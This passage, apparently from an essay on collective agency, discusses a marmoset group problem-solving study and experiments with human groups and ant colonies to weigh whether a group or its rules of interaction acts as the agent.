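A group can also seem more capable than its members simply because more animals are trying. Suppose one animal working alone solves a puzzle 30% of the time. If four animals work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A group of four that succeeds 76% of the time has therefore gained nothing from interacting. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compares real groups of these small monkeys with a baseline of this kind, "virtual groups" made by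 pooling the scores of animals tested alone.

The real groups were more likely to solve the puzzles, and they solved them faster. The monkeys were less cautious in company, but this did not fully explain their success. They also kept trying longer, especially after another monkey had solved a difficult task. Interaction therefore improved the members' own performance. This is evidence against explaining the group's success by its members' separate abilities, but it gives little support for a group-level solver, because individual monkeys still solved the puzzles.

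### Whether the group or its protocol acts

Across these experiments, the rules of interaction often explain performance better than the identity of the members. The evidence is strongest for the human groups and the ant trails, and weaker for the harvester ants, whose differences may come from their bodies. But these results don't establish the protocol view, because someone who thinks the group is the agent also expects its rules to affect its performance.

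The people in the maze tried to get the load through whether or not they could talk, so their goal stayed the same under different rules, as the group view predicts. But each of them already had that goal, just as the walkers in Critch's example already intended to reach the restaurant, so the result does not show that the group had a goal of its own. The ants provide no comparable case, because the researchers did not give one colony two different sets of rules.

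A process that moved into new members and kept both its goal and its progress would favour the protocol view. A daughter colony of harvester ants has entirely new members and inherits a way of responding, but it inherits no progress because the young queen starts without her mother's workers or stored seed. An army ant bridge keeps its position while ants join and leave it, but its members change gradually, so one can equally say that the same group persists.

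An experimenter could get closer by connecting a nest to food with a bridge that has a short branch and a long one. One colony would use the bridge until most of its traffic was on the short branch. The experimenter would then remove all the ants and connect the bridge to a second colony of the same species. If the new ants followed the existing scent and kept to the short branch, they would have inherited the first colony's progress without sharing any of its members. A defender of the protocol view could call this the same process continuing in different ants, while a defender of the group view could say that the second colony was a separate group using the first colony's marks.

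The experiment would be more informative if the second colony's ants were already full. They would probably make few trips, however strong the scent, because full nestmates slow a forager's unloading and keep her inside. The new colony would then have the route to the food without the goal of collecting it. A defender of the protocol view could answer that the protocol also includes what happens inside the nest, such as how ants share food and how full they are. To transfer all of that, the experimenter would have to move the first colony's ants as well.
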